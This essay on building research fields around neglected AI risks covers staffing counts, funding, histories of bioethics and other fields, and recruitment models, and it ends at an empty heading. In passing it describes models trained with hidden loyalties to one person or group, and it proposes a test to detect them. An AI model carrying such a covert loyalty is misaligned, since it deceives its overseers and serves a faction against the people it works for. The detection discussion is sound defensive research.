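# Building research communities around neglected AI risks: recruitment, training and retention

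## What makes an AI risk neglected, and what a research field consists of

AI safety is work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, and some concerns law, policy and public debate. Roughly a thousand or more people work on it full time, and much of their effort goes into a few subjects, such as making AI systems do what their developers intend. Other risks have a few dozen researchers or fewer. A neglected AI risk is one that few people study relative to the harm it could do.

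Field-building is work meant to increase the number, skill or effectiveness of the people in a research field, such as teaching an introductory course, funding a research post or organising a conference. Some funders call it capacity-building. Research or policy work on the risk itself is called direct work.

The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, looks for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. One can write these criteria as a product. The good that one more person does equals:

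(good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percent of the problem solved per 1% more people) × (percent more people per person added)

The three factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness depends only on how many people already work on the problem. One recruit enlarges a field of 1,000 people by 0.1% and a field of 20 (an invented figure) by 5%. If the two problems were equal in scale and solvability, the recruit would do fifty times as much good in the smaller field.

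That factor of fifty assumes that every doubling of a field produces the same progress, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. This is reasonable over much of the range, because early researchers take the easiest questions and leave harder ones to those who follow. It is doubtful for the smallest fields, where someone who joins three others may find no supervisor, no agreed questions and no referees who know the subject, and may well achieve less than the hundredth member of an established field. A low headcount is therefore a reason to look closely at a risk, but it is not enough to decide whether the next step is to recruit.

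### People and money in AI safety as a whole

The most detailed count of the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which measures full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among several people. McAleese listed the organisations he could find, looked at each one's staff page, its people on LinkedIn and its publications, and then made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of FTEs. His total was about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. His earlier count, for 2022, gave 300 and 100. Benjamin Hilton's *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) also gave a total of about 400 for that period, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. These numbers are imprecise enough that the top of that interval is not far below the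 2025 count.

The rise from 400 to 1,100 people in three years probably overstates the field's growth, since McAleese included more organisations in the second count. The curves he fitted to his 2025 data show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. At those rates, the field would have had about 570 people in 2022 and roughly doubled to reach 1,100 in 2025. But these curves understate growth, because McAleese assigned each organisation its current staff count for every year since its founding. His data therefore give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, for example, which inflates the early totals. The field probably grew by somewhere between a doubling and a near-tripling.

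McAleese's total leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time, or who do so at institutions without a recognisable safety group. He accepted that there could be many of them. His non-technical list includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. On the other hand, he counted 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study AI's effects on society in general. One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the true number for 2025 might therefore be 50% to 100% higher.

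No one appears to have published a comparable count for 2026, but McAleese's total of 1,100 may now be too low. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. If the field had only 1,100 people, about nine in ten would be former BlueDot students, which is hard to believe. Either the field is much larger than that, or BlueDot defines a job in AI safety more broadly than McAleese does.

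Funding for AI safety has grown faster than the number of people working on it. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure comes from Coefficient, which had not made it public by August 2026. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and a former employer of the guide's writer. 80,000 Hours guesses that all donors together had given under $5 billion by the middle of 2026, not counting what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

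These sums are not broken down by risk, and a particular risk can go unfunded even in a well-funded field. Coefficient's grantmakers, the staff who find and assess projects, routinely report that they don't have time to give away all the money they could. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without the extra person the money usually stays unspent for another year. Grantmakers have more work to do on a subject with no organisations or proposals than on one where applicants are already waiting, because someone must first think of the project and persuade a founder to start it.

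### Five risks with small research communities

AI welfare is the study of whether anything can harm or benefit an AI system, and what that would imply. The danger is that companies create very large numbers of systems that can be harmed and mistreat them, through indifference or because nobody can tell what the systems experience. People could also make the opposite error, by making sacrifices to protect machines that feel nothing.

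An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Such suffering could occur if digital minds capable of suffering became extremely numerous, or if a powerful system carried out cruel threats to achieve its goals. Some people who disagree about whether present AI systems feel anything can still agree that such a future is worth preventing.

AI systems acting for rival states or firms could come into conflict. They may bargain, threaten and retaliate faster than people can intervene, and the result may be disastrous for everyone even if each system follows its owner's instructions. Researchers in cooperative AI work on this problem by studying how AI systems and the people using them can cooperate and avoid conflict.

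The risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power comes from people who would use AI to take control. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. Rose Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for 80,000 Hours, that a small group with enough capable AI systems could seize power without them. For example, military systems might obey one official instead of the law, or a developer might train a hidden loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later adopt.

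In gradual disempowerment, people hand over more and more of the economy, politics and culture to AI systems because each step is advantageous, and lose influence as they do so. This doesn't require a coup, and Fenwick (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment*, describes how it could happen even if developers succeed in preventing AI systems from seeking power. He also reports disagreement about how serious the problem is and how it relates to other worries about alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

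The best available headcounts for the five, with the most heavily staffed area for comparison, are these:

| Risk | People working on it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI systems (alignment and control) | around 1,000 | 80,000 Hours |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | a few dozen, fewer of them full time | 80,000 Hours, updated December 2025 |
| Conflict between AI systems | 11 FTEs in two groups | McAleese, 2025 |
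| S-risk | 5 FTEs at one organisation | McAleese, 2025 |
| AI welfare | no count found | |
| Gradual disempowerment | no count found | |

No breakdown of funding across these risks appears to exist either. The first headcount is a round number without a stated method, and it exceeds the 600 technical FTEs that McAleese found, so it may include policy staff or later growth. The eleven people in the third row are those McAleese listed under "multi-agent alignment", eight in computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's group and three at Softmax. The five in the fourth row work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose staff also study conflict between AI systems, so one cannot add the third and fourth rows together.

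McAleese put each technical organisation in a single category, so two people working on conflict between AI systems at a large laboratory would be counted under the laboratory's main subject. His figures for small topics are therefore lower bounds. Even so, the difference is large. His table has about 120 FTEs at organisations listed under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which is more than ten times the number under multi-agent alignment. It has no category for AI welfare or gradual disempowerment. AI welfare may be missing because the field is defined as protecting humanity from AI, which does not obviously include asking whether AI needs protection.

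How neglected a risk appears also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many lawyers, officials, academics and campaigners work on the concentration of power, and the few dozen people in the table are only those who focus on AI as its cause. Philosophers and neuroscientists have likewise studied consciousness for decades without asking about language models. Researchers working on either risk might recruit people and borrow methods from these related fields, and in that respect they are better placed than their numbers suggest.

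Even closely related risks can need separate communities. In *New 80k problem profile* (2025), which introduces her profile, Hadshar distinguished deliberate power grabs from gradual disempowerment and observed that people often work on measures that would help with only one of them. Rules against secret loyalties in military AI, for instance, would do little for a population whose labour had lost its value. A count of everyone working on "power and AI" could therefore look adequate even if nobody was working on one of the two risks. 80,000 Hours also lists them separately, with extreme power concentration as a core problem and gradual disempowerment, s-risks and the moral status of digital minds as emerging priorities.

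80,000 Hours does not advise everyone to work on these risks, even though they are neglected. Hadshar's profile of AI-enabled concentration of power leaves open how tractable the problem is, because so few people have tried to solve it. Hadshar advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because the subject is young and badly executed plans could backfire, but thinks working on it is probably the best option for people who are well placed to do so.

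### What a field needs, and how people enter it

A research field needs questions that a newcomer can start on. These usually come from a research agenda, a published list of such questions with reasons and methods. The field also needs people to do the research and experienced researchers to mentor them through their first projects. It needs jobs, and money to fund them, so that people can stay after their training. It also needs places to publish, so that results spread and young researchers have work that hiring committees will recognise.

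Each of these is hard to obtain without the others. A student cannot begin without a mentor, and a mentor has little to offer without a question of manageable size. A funder must wait for a proposal or look for someone to write one. Progress can therefore be slow for the first few people in a field, and one missing piece may hold back a subject that has money and interested students.

AI safety as a whole now has most of the parts of a research field. Its research appears regularly at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and its researchers share offices at Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. It still lacks experience. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many people early in their careers and few experienced managers, in which experienced staff sometimes manage others out of necessity. This is a bigger problem for a community of a few dozen, because the few people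 able to supervise newcomers often also write most of its papers.

People usually enter the field through a course, then a fellowship, then a job. A newcomer might join a university group or take a BlueDot course to learn the main arguments. A fellowship is a paid programme, usually lasting a few months, in which participants do research under a mentor. MATS is a leading fellowship for research on AI safety, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs one for people who want to work on policy. Successful fellows then look for jobs at research nonprofits, AI companies, universities or government bodies. Some people skip stages, and someone with a doctorate in a relevant subject may go straight to a job.

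Competition on this route has grown quickly. Kairos (2026), an organisation that supports university groups and runs the research-training programme SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos said many of the new applications were weaker, although the number of strong ones had also risen. A neglected risk benefits from this interest only if the route includes it. If the introductory course doesn't cover AI welfare, few students will ask to study it, and if no mentor offers a project on it, those who do ask will work on something else.

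80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, and around 300 fellows for work other than research. Both organisations have an interest in this forecast, because they jointly run a residency for generalists, people who manage programmes, build organisations or recruit. The number of fellows is also a poor guide to the number of new researchers, since one person may complete several programmes and another may leave the field afterwards. Still, 2,000 is nearly twice McAleese's count of everyone in AI safety in 2025. If one in a hundred research fellows worked on the risk of AI-enabled seizure of power, that would add 20 people to a community of a few dozen.

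The gap between 2,000 and 300 matters more for a new subject than for an established one, because a new subject has no organisations for researchers to join until someone founds and runs them. In one example of the shortage, 80,000 Hours reports that a round of the IAPS policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while a vacancy for someone to help run it drew only a few qualified candidates. Field-builders have begun to respond, and Kairos reports that MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders.

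## How earlier fields grew around new risks

Some earlier fields built around new problems gained professorships, journals and influence over the law within about fifteen years, while others have stayed tiny for decades. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons that the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, could apply to research on the risks of advanced AI. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and several other fields more quickly. He concluded that people have tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

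### Bioethics

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. Until the 1960s, American doctors settled these questions themselves, and the profession gave them little study. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association let each physician interpret its ethical principles for himself. Robert Baker, whose history of the subject Muehlhauser quotes, argues that this left American medicine with nobody to speak for it when harder questions arose.

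The questions that gave rise to bioethics emerged in the 1960s. Surgeons began to transplant hearts, dialysis could keep some but not all patients with kidney failure alive, and in 1966 Henry Beecher exposed abuses in experiments on human subjects. Worried scientists and theologians discussed these questions at one conference after another. In a review of the papers from one meeting, James Gustafson wrote that the subject now needed centres where staff could work on it long term.

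Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center, a bioethics centre, in 1969. Their money came mainly from John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Rockefeller advised them to stay out of the universities, and they did. They planned for at most four or five staff and an annual budget of under $500,000, but by 1980 they had 15 staff and a budget of nearly $1 million. The centre published what became the field's leading journal, and Callahan recalled that its summer workshops gave many people their first systematic introduction to bioethics.

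The Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million to establish a second centre, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It built a research library and edited an encyclopedia and a bibliography, so that newcomers could find earlier work. In 1974 the philosopher Samuel Gorovitz organised a summer conference at Haverford College that drew a large number of philosophers into a field where most of the ethicists had been theologians. Callahan remembered a constant struggle to make the philosophers tolerate theologians at project meetings, and the theologians gradually lost influence.

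Many doctors objected to this. When Senator Walter Mondale held hearings in 1968 on a proposed medical ethics commission, Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told him he was "seeing ghosts where there are no ghosts". Mondale kept reintroducing his proposal, and in 1974 the government set up a national commission on research with human subjects. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute joined its staff two years later and wrote the Belmont Report, one of the most influential documents in the field. He was also writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with his colleague James Childress.

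There was little demand for a medical ethics textbook when Beauchamp and Childress began writing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and their instructors needed a textbook. Doctors had written none of their own, so medical students learned the subject in the terms Beauchamp and Childress had chosen.

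Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Even adjusted for inflation, that is much less than the $400 million or more that Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. He thinks the money probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. He also thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without it, though he says this is hard to know. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who wrote a history of bioethics, consider it highly likely that the field would have been "stillborn" without grants from foundations and federal agencies.

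Baker's comparison with Europe suggests that money was only part of the explanation. European hospitals had the same new technologies, but medical societies there had never given up their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the rules for euthanasia with the legal authorities and involved no bioethicists in any major decision. On this account, the American founders succeeded because an established profession had given up its authority over ethics. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how much money European bioethicists had.

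Lawyers and political scientists already claim the concentration of power as their subject, so newcomers who study AI-enabled coups will have to work or compete with them. No profession has a comparable claim to the welfare of AI systems. This makes it easier for a small group to become the recognised experts, but also more important that their first answers are right. In bioethics, early laws and court decisions still have a disproportionate effect, and critics such as Tom Koch argue that the field's founders replaced a sound medical ethic with an artificially simple one.

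### Law and economics

Another small group changed American law schools by applying economics to legal questions. This field, known as law and economics, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because a conservative foundation, the Volker Fund, paid to bring Aaron Director there. Muehlhauser's account of the field follows a history by Steven Teles.

Much of the later growth of law and economics was due to one organiser, Henry Manne. He ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and later a similar programme for federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. He also founded the first law-school centre for the subject, in Miami, and a fellowship that paid for economics students to take law degrees. Of its 33 fellows, 16 obtained academic posts, mostly in law schools. Nobody knows how many of the 16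 would have done so without him, since people willing to take a second degree in a new subject are unusually likely to become academics anyway.

Following the model of Manne's centre, the John M. Olin Foundation began paying for similar programmes at leading law schools in the 1980s. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted them too. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field between 1985 and 1989. The research was also easy at first. Douglas Baird, later dean of the law school at Chicago, recalled articles that went from first idea to acceptance by a major journal in four days, because nobody had yet asked simple economic questions about family law or bankruptcy.

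Conservative lawyers outside the universities did much worse in the same period. They had set up public-interest law firms region by region and relied on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever a government intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised this strategy in a report for the Scaife Foundation. He recommended that the firms organise by issue, move near Washington, depend less on business and compete for law students. Several foundations withdrew money from the activities he had criticised, and by the 1990s they had moved it to organisations that followed his advice, including the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers.

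This episode is useful because it shows one movement's failures as well as its successes. Funding organisations was an obvious method, but the first ones achieved little. The funders learned this because someone examined the results, and they were willing to act on what he wrote.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after medicine can do no more for them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. The practice began in the 1960s, and by about 2015 companies had preserved only around 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build objects one atom at a time. Eric Drexler described it in a 1986 book, and despite steady advocacy since then, it has received little money or scientific attention.

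Muehlhauser noticed that the two fields had made similar choices. Their advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they attracted a great deal of press coverage. They were also dismissive of the established scientists closest to them, the cryobiologists and the chemists, who resented seeing unproven ideas get more attention than their own research. Some of these scientists suspected, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in large sums of money.

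The cryobiologists then kept cryonicists out of their profession. According to Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, they called cryonicists frauds until threatened with a lawsuit, changed the rules of their societies to block new members who practised cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser warns that Darwin may be biased.

In December 2003, Drexler's field turned away from his programme of molecular assembly. A chemistry magazine printed an exchange of letters in which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley declared molecular assembly impossible. Two days later, President George W. Bush signed an act that provided $3.7 billion for research at the molecular scale. The act earmarked none of the money for Drexler's programme. Most of it went to new materials that chemists could make by variations on conventional methods, and "nanotechnology" now mostly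 refers to that work.

Muehlhauser himself suggests a simpler explanation for these failures, that it may be impossible to revive frozen people or build molecular assemblers. If so, more tact would have changed little. The advocates may also have turned to the public because scientists had already rejected them. Popular writing does not always harm a young field, either. Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* appeared in *Reader's Digest* in 1945, early in the rise of neoliberalism, the movement to revive free-market economics. Unlike the cryonicists, Hayek and his allies spent the following decades winning over academics.

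The two cases therefore support only modest advice for a new AI risk. Treating neuroscientists or machine-learning researchers with respect has little downside, and neither does having technical work ready before seeking press coverage. A field that does both may still fail if its main claims are wrong.

### Frickel and Gross's theory of intellectual movements

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005) that new schools of research grow much as social movements do. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars, and this resistance distinguishes it from ordinary science. Frickel also wrote *Chemical Consequences*, a book on scientist activism and the rise of genetic toxicology, the study of chemicals that damage genes.

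Frickel and Gross make four claims about when intellectual movements arise and succeed. In an interview with Frickel, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) describes these claims as a starting point that seemed promising in the cases studied by then.

They first argue that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies in their field. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, explains their reasoning that breaking with the mainstream is risky, and established scholars have the freedom and resources to do it. Bioethics fits this fairly well, since leading medical scientists were among those who voiced doubts at the conferences of the 1960s. Yet some of the most famous surgeons of the time opposed it, so a new field evidently doesn't need the support of most prominent people. A Nobel laureate opposed Drexler,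 who had no supporter of similar standing in the dispute.

Their second proposition is that movements do better when they have access to resources, above all jobs, research money, prestige and places to publish. Bioethics and law and economics had all of these, while cryonics and molecular nanotechnology survived on philanthropy and had few academic posts. But success also attracts resources. Callahan found it easier to raise money for the Hastings Center as time went on, so comparing rich and poor fields will exaggerate the effect of money.

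Some ideas also have wealthier backers than others. Muehlhauser suspects that neoliberalism succeeded largely because its policies benefited big business and wealthy people, who could pay to spread them. Research on AI welfare or AI-enabled coups has no comparable backers, and its recommendations could impose costs on AI companies, which have far more money than the researchers.

In their third proposition, Frickel and Gross expect a movement to do better if its members can spend time with possible recruits in local settings such as university departments, laboratories and especially graduate programmes. This fits all the histories. The Kennedy Institute had its graduate students and Manne had his seminars, while the cryobiologists' new rules kept cryonicists out of the societies where they might have found recruits. The Hastings Center had no university department, but its summer workshops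 and visiting scholars seem to have served the same purpose. Of the four propositions, this is the easiest for someone starting a field to act on.

Finally, they argue that a movement's success depends on whether its members present their ideas in a way that appeals to people already in the field. The cryonicists and Drexler's supporters failed to do this. Bioethics is harder to fit to this argument, because many doctors never warmed to it. According to Callahan, the national commission valued language that would be influential in public debate, and the philosophers and lawyers provided it. Bioethicists won over senators, judges and medical-school deans, and doctors then had to accept the result. A field concerned with AI could likewise grow by persuading governments, even if AI companies remained unconvinced.

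The propositions are loose enough that most histories can be made to fit them. They don't specify how much money or how many recruits a movement needs. Frickel told Muehlhauser that, as a recipe for building a movement, the theory was "still under development". The theory also deliberately excludes the question of whether a movement's ideas are correct. Frickel and Gross treat the acceptance of ideas as a social process, and Frickel says winning ideas are those whose champions organise support for them. That may be a sensible way to study the history of science, but a funder considering a new field like molecular nanotechnology also needs to know whether the technology could work.

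### Epidemic models of how fields recruit

Physicists and mathematicians have tried to describe recruitment with numbers instead of case histories. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, adapted a model of infectious disease. They divide the N people in and around a field into four groups. S people are susceptible, meaning that they could take up the subject. E have encountered it and are still learning, I publish on it and can pass it on, and R have stopped publishing on it. The groups change over time as follows:

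dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term ΛN is the flow of new people, such as graduate students, into the susceptible group. The term βSI/N is the number who encounter the subject each year through someone who works on it, and β measures how effective such contacts are. Learners publish their first paper after an average of 1/κ years, but repeated contact with active researchers, measured by ρ, shortens this time. Researchers remain active for an average of 1/γ years.

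While nearly everyone is still susceptible, each active researcher draws in β people a year for 1/γ years, or β/γ people in total. Epidemiologists call this the reproductive number. Suppose each researcher in a small field brings in one newcomer every two years. The field grows if researchers stay for six years, because each recruits three people, but shrinks if they leave after eighteen months, because each then recruits an average of 0.75. In this model, doubling the time people stay is therefore as useful as doubling the rate at which they recruit.

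The model followed the growth in authors closely in six fields. The estimates below come from the best fits, with the two durations calculated from κ and γ:

| Field | Years of learning before publishing | Years active | Reproductive number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
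| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The learning times are plausible, since they are about as long as a doctorate or a postdoctoral post. The value of 64 for cosmological inflation, a theory of the early universe, is much less plausible. The number of authors in that field rose in almost a straight line for more than twenty years, and the best fit depended mainly on how fast the pool of possible recruits grew. The contact rate had little effect on the curve, so the value does not show that each cosmologist recruited 64 others.

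A good fit is also weak evidence that people recruit one another in person. The model assumes that they do, and the researchers could adjust nine numbers for each field to match a smooth curve of cumulative authors. An outbreak or a large funding programme could produce a similar curve by drawing in people who had never met anyone in the field. Research on H5N1 took off after the first human cases appeared in Hong Kong in 1997. For quantum computing, the researchers had to make the recruitment pool start growing in 1990 to reproduce two decades of slow progress followed by a rapid rise.

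The estimates for ρ are consistent with this. If newcomers needed long and repeated contact with people already in a field, one would expect ρ to be large. It was zero or close to zero in four of the six fields, modest in quantum computing, and large only in research on prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that persistent contact may not have been essential, or that capturing it would take a different kind of model.

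*The power of a good idea*, by Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, provides better evidence for personal contact. It examined the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that help physicists organise long calculations. David Kaiser, a member of the team, had used letters, preprints, lecture notes and interviews to reconstruct who learned the method from whom in the United States and Britain between 1949 and 1954. The team searched the main physics journals page by page for users of the diagrams, because many authors cited the original papers without using the diagrams and others used them without citing the papers.

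In those early years, physicists almost always learned the diagrams from another person, such as an informal teacher or a colleague. The method spread quickly in Japan, where researchers had already developed something similar, and slowly in the Soviet Union, where the Cold War cut physicists off from the West and institutions resisted the method. Textbooks later let physicists learn the diagrams without a teacher. The team cautions that its findings may not apply to every kind of idea, because the diagrams are a calculating tool that takes practice.

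Research skills in a new AI field may spread more like the diagrams than like news. Learning how to test whether a language model has preferences, for instance, probably involves much judgement that nobody has written down. If so, the small number of early mentors will limit the field's growth until someone produces good teaching materials.

The 2008 study also compared the number of new authors in a year with the number of new papers. In the two physics fields and the two technological ones, papers rose faster than authors. Twice as many new authors came with about 2.5 times as many new papers on carbon nanotubes, but only about 1.7 times as many on prions. The carbon nanotube figure doesn't support the usual expectation that each extra researcher adds less than the one before, although paper counts don't measure quality.

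Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied co-authorship in nine fields. A new subject usually begins with separate groups of co-authors, and in all nine fields these groups eventually merged into one network that linked most authors. They suggest that funders could treat the merger as a sign that a topic has become a field, because people from different groups can only collaborate once they share questions and methods. The groups merged when H5N1 research had 18 authors, prion research had 61 and sustainability science had 6,285. The small numbers in biomedicine are probably due in part to its custom of listing many authors on a paper, so the number of authors alone cannot show whether a community has reached this stage.

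In every field in their earlier work except cold fusion, the average researcher gained more co-authors as the field grew. Cold fusion was a supposed nuclear reaction at room temperature that most physicists rejected. The exception would make sense if its researchers never agreed on a method that worked, but it is only one failed field.

Nine fields chosen by hand might also be unusual. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) partly addresses this worry by sorting more than 189,000 articles into fields by content and finding the same merger in many of them. But a subject that three people published on and then abandoned would hardly show up in such data, and someone starting a field most needs to know about failures of this kind.

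### Do the obvious methods work?

Muehlhauser concluded that methods for building new fields often work, but his sample was likely to support that conclusion. He chose cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk research in 2016 and partly for the availability of good sources. Historians seldom write about fields that disappear early, whereas bioethics had five English-language books on its history by 2013. Even cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, his two examples of slow growth, had survived long enough for their advocates to write about them.

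Suppose funders paid for workshops and fellowships in 50 new subjects, and five of these became established fields. A historian who studied only those five would find workshops and fellowships in every one. These methods would seem effective, even though they had failed in the other 45 subjects and some of the five might have grown without them.

The other histories the funder commissioned do little to correct this. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* lists studies of the passage of the Affordable Care Act, the campaign for same-sex marriage and the fall in the price of antiretroviral drugs, all of them successes for campaigners. Frickel made a related criticism of his own discipline when Muehlhauser interviewed him. He said that a case study describes one movement in detail and by design does not support general conclusions, so he wanted researchers to compare movements across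 disciplines, countries and periods.

He also suspected that new fields come in waves. Social psychology and criminology both emerged in the 1930s, and universities began to offer degrees in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies in the 1970s. If conditions at certain times favour new fields in general, founders and funders get credit for some success that was due to timing.

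Outside events mattered in several of these histories. In a 1983 survey, only 4.3% of the larger American hospitals had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model law for establishing them, and by 1985 the share was 60%. Workshops or fellowships probably could not have had such an effect in two years. Neoliberal economists had been meeting since 1938, but their ideas became dominant only after high inflation and unemployment discredited the alternative in the 1970s. Prion research grew during the public alarm over mad cow disease and slowed when funding fell in the late 1990s.

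The early work was still useful. When the government wanted advice on medical ethics, bioethicists had already spent several years on the subject and had people ready to join the commission's staff. A crisis can suddenly create demand for experts, but training them takes years, which is a good reason to fund a small group before anyone asks for its advice. But the wait can be very long, as it was for the neoliberals, and there is no record of how many groups prepared to give advice that was never sought.

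## Setting the first research questions and founding the first institutions

A group that trains experts before anyone asks for their advice must give them something to work on in the meantime. Someone who believes that AI could help a small group seize a country may still have no idea what to do about it, and will probably move to a subject such as interpretability, where a supervisor can suggest a project in the first week. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, by a writer from EuroSafeAI, a small research group, reports that most people seem to agree that the danger is large and that few people work on it, but many aren't sure what they could do.

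### What a usable research agenda contains

A newcomer can start from a research agenda that defines a problem, suggests first projects and methods for them, and explains what would count as an answer.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They worried that a vaguer term would absorb neighbouring ideas such as trustworthy or beneficial AI, so they also explained what it excluded. Alignment mostly concerns a "vertical" relationship, in which a machine should do what one person wants. Cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" relationships between parties whose interests all count, and takes their basic preferences as given. For example, getting a shopping assistant to obey its owner is an alignment problem, while getting two owners'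 assistants to strike a bargain without cheating each other is a problem for cooperative AI.

To find its first projects, the team looked for a gap in existing research. Many famous results in machine learning came from two-player games such as chess, Go and poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so cooperation is impossible. Such games are unusual. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes, the great majority give the players some common interest.

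Dafoe and colleagues then used keywords to sort papers on multi-agent problems by the kind of game they studied. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, work on pure conflict received around 10–15% of citations to such papers, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They acknowledged that the keywords were a rough proxy. Researchers had also favoured pure conflict partly because its mathematics is easier, so the comparison can't show that other games would be more rewarding to study. But it suggested that people with ordinary training in machine learning could start by applying familiar methods to games with mixed motives.

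The team also wanted tasks in which cooperative skill was essential, difficult, learnable and measurable. A measurable task lets people contribute without changing jobs or finding a supervisor, because they can see from their score whether they have made progress. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) records that one competition with such tasks, the Concordia Contest at NeurIPS in 2024, attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions. All of the participants tried one of the field's problems, though few are likely to have become researchers in it.

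Specifying what would count as an answer is often the hardest part of setting a first research question. Consider secret loyalties, in which an AI model covertly serves one person or group. In a hypothetical first project, one team trains ten small models to favour a fictional politician and ten without any such loyalty. A second team examines all twenty without knowing which are which. It identifies eight of the ten models trained to favour the politician and wrongly flags one of the others.

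Whether this result is good enough depends on how people would use the test. Suppose that one real model in 100 has a secret loyalty. Among 1,000 models, the test would catch 8 of the 10 disloyal ones and wrongly flag 99 of the other 990, so only about 7% of the flagged models would be disloyal. For that share to reach half, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. If an agenda states such a target, instead of asking only for "methods of detecting secret loyalties", researchers don't have to guess it and can tell when they have finished. Even if a test meets the target, a skilled adversary might hide a loyalty better than the first team did.

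AI welfare has good first projects but no agreed test for its main question. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the potential wellbeing of AI systems, suggests some to prospective fellows in *Dillon Plunkett*, a MATS page named after Eleos's chief scientist. One project is to study when and why a model's stated preferences differ from those its choices reveal. A student could ask a model which tasks it prefers, repeatedly offer it a choice between them, and compare the results. Neither result would settle whether the model feels anything, but the project may still be worthwhile because a company that wants to respect a model's preferences must first know whether it has stable ones.

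An agenda should also consider how the research could do harm. Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that understanding others helps with deception as well as cooperation, and that commitments make threats credible as well as promises. They suggested that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill would still tend to be beneficial, because improvements in cooperation add up while improvements in coercion partly cancel out. Two chess players who both train, for example, remain evenly matched. But if one company or state had far better negotiating systems than everyone else, its coercive advantage would not cancel out.

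### How the five communities began

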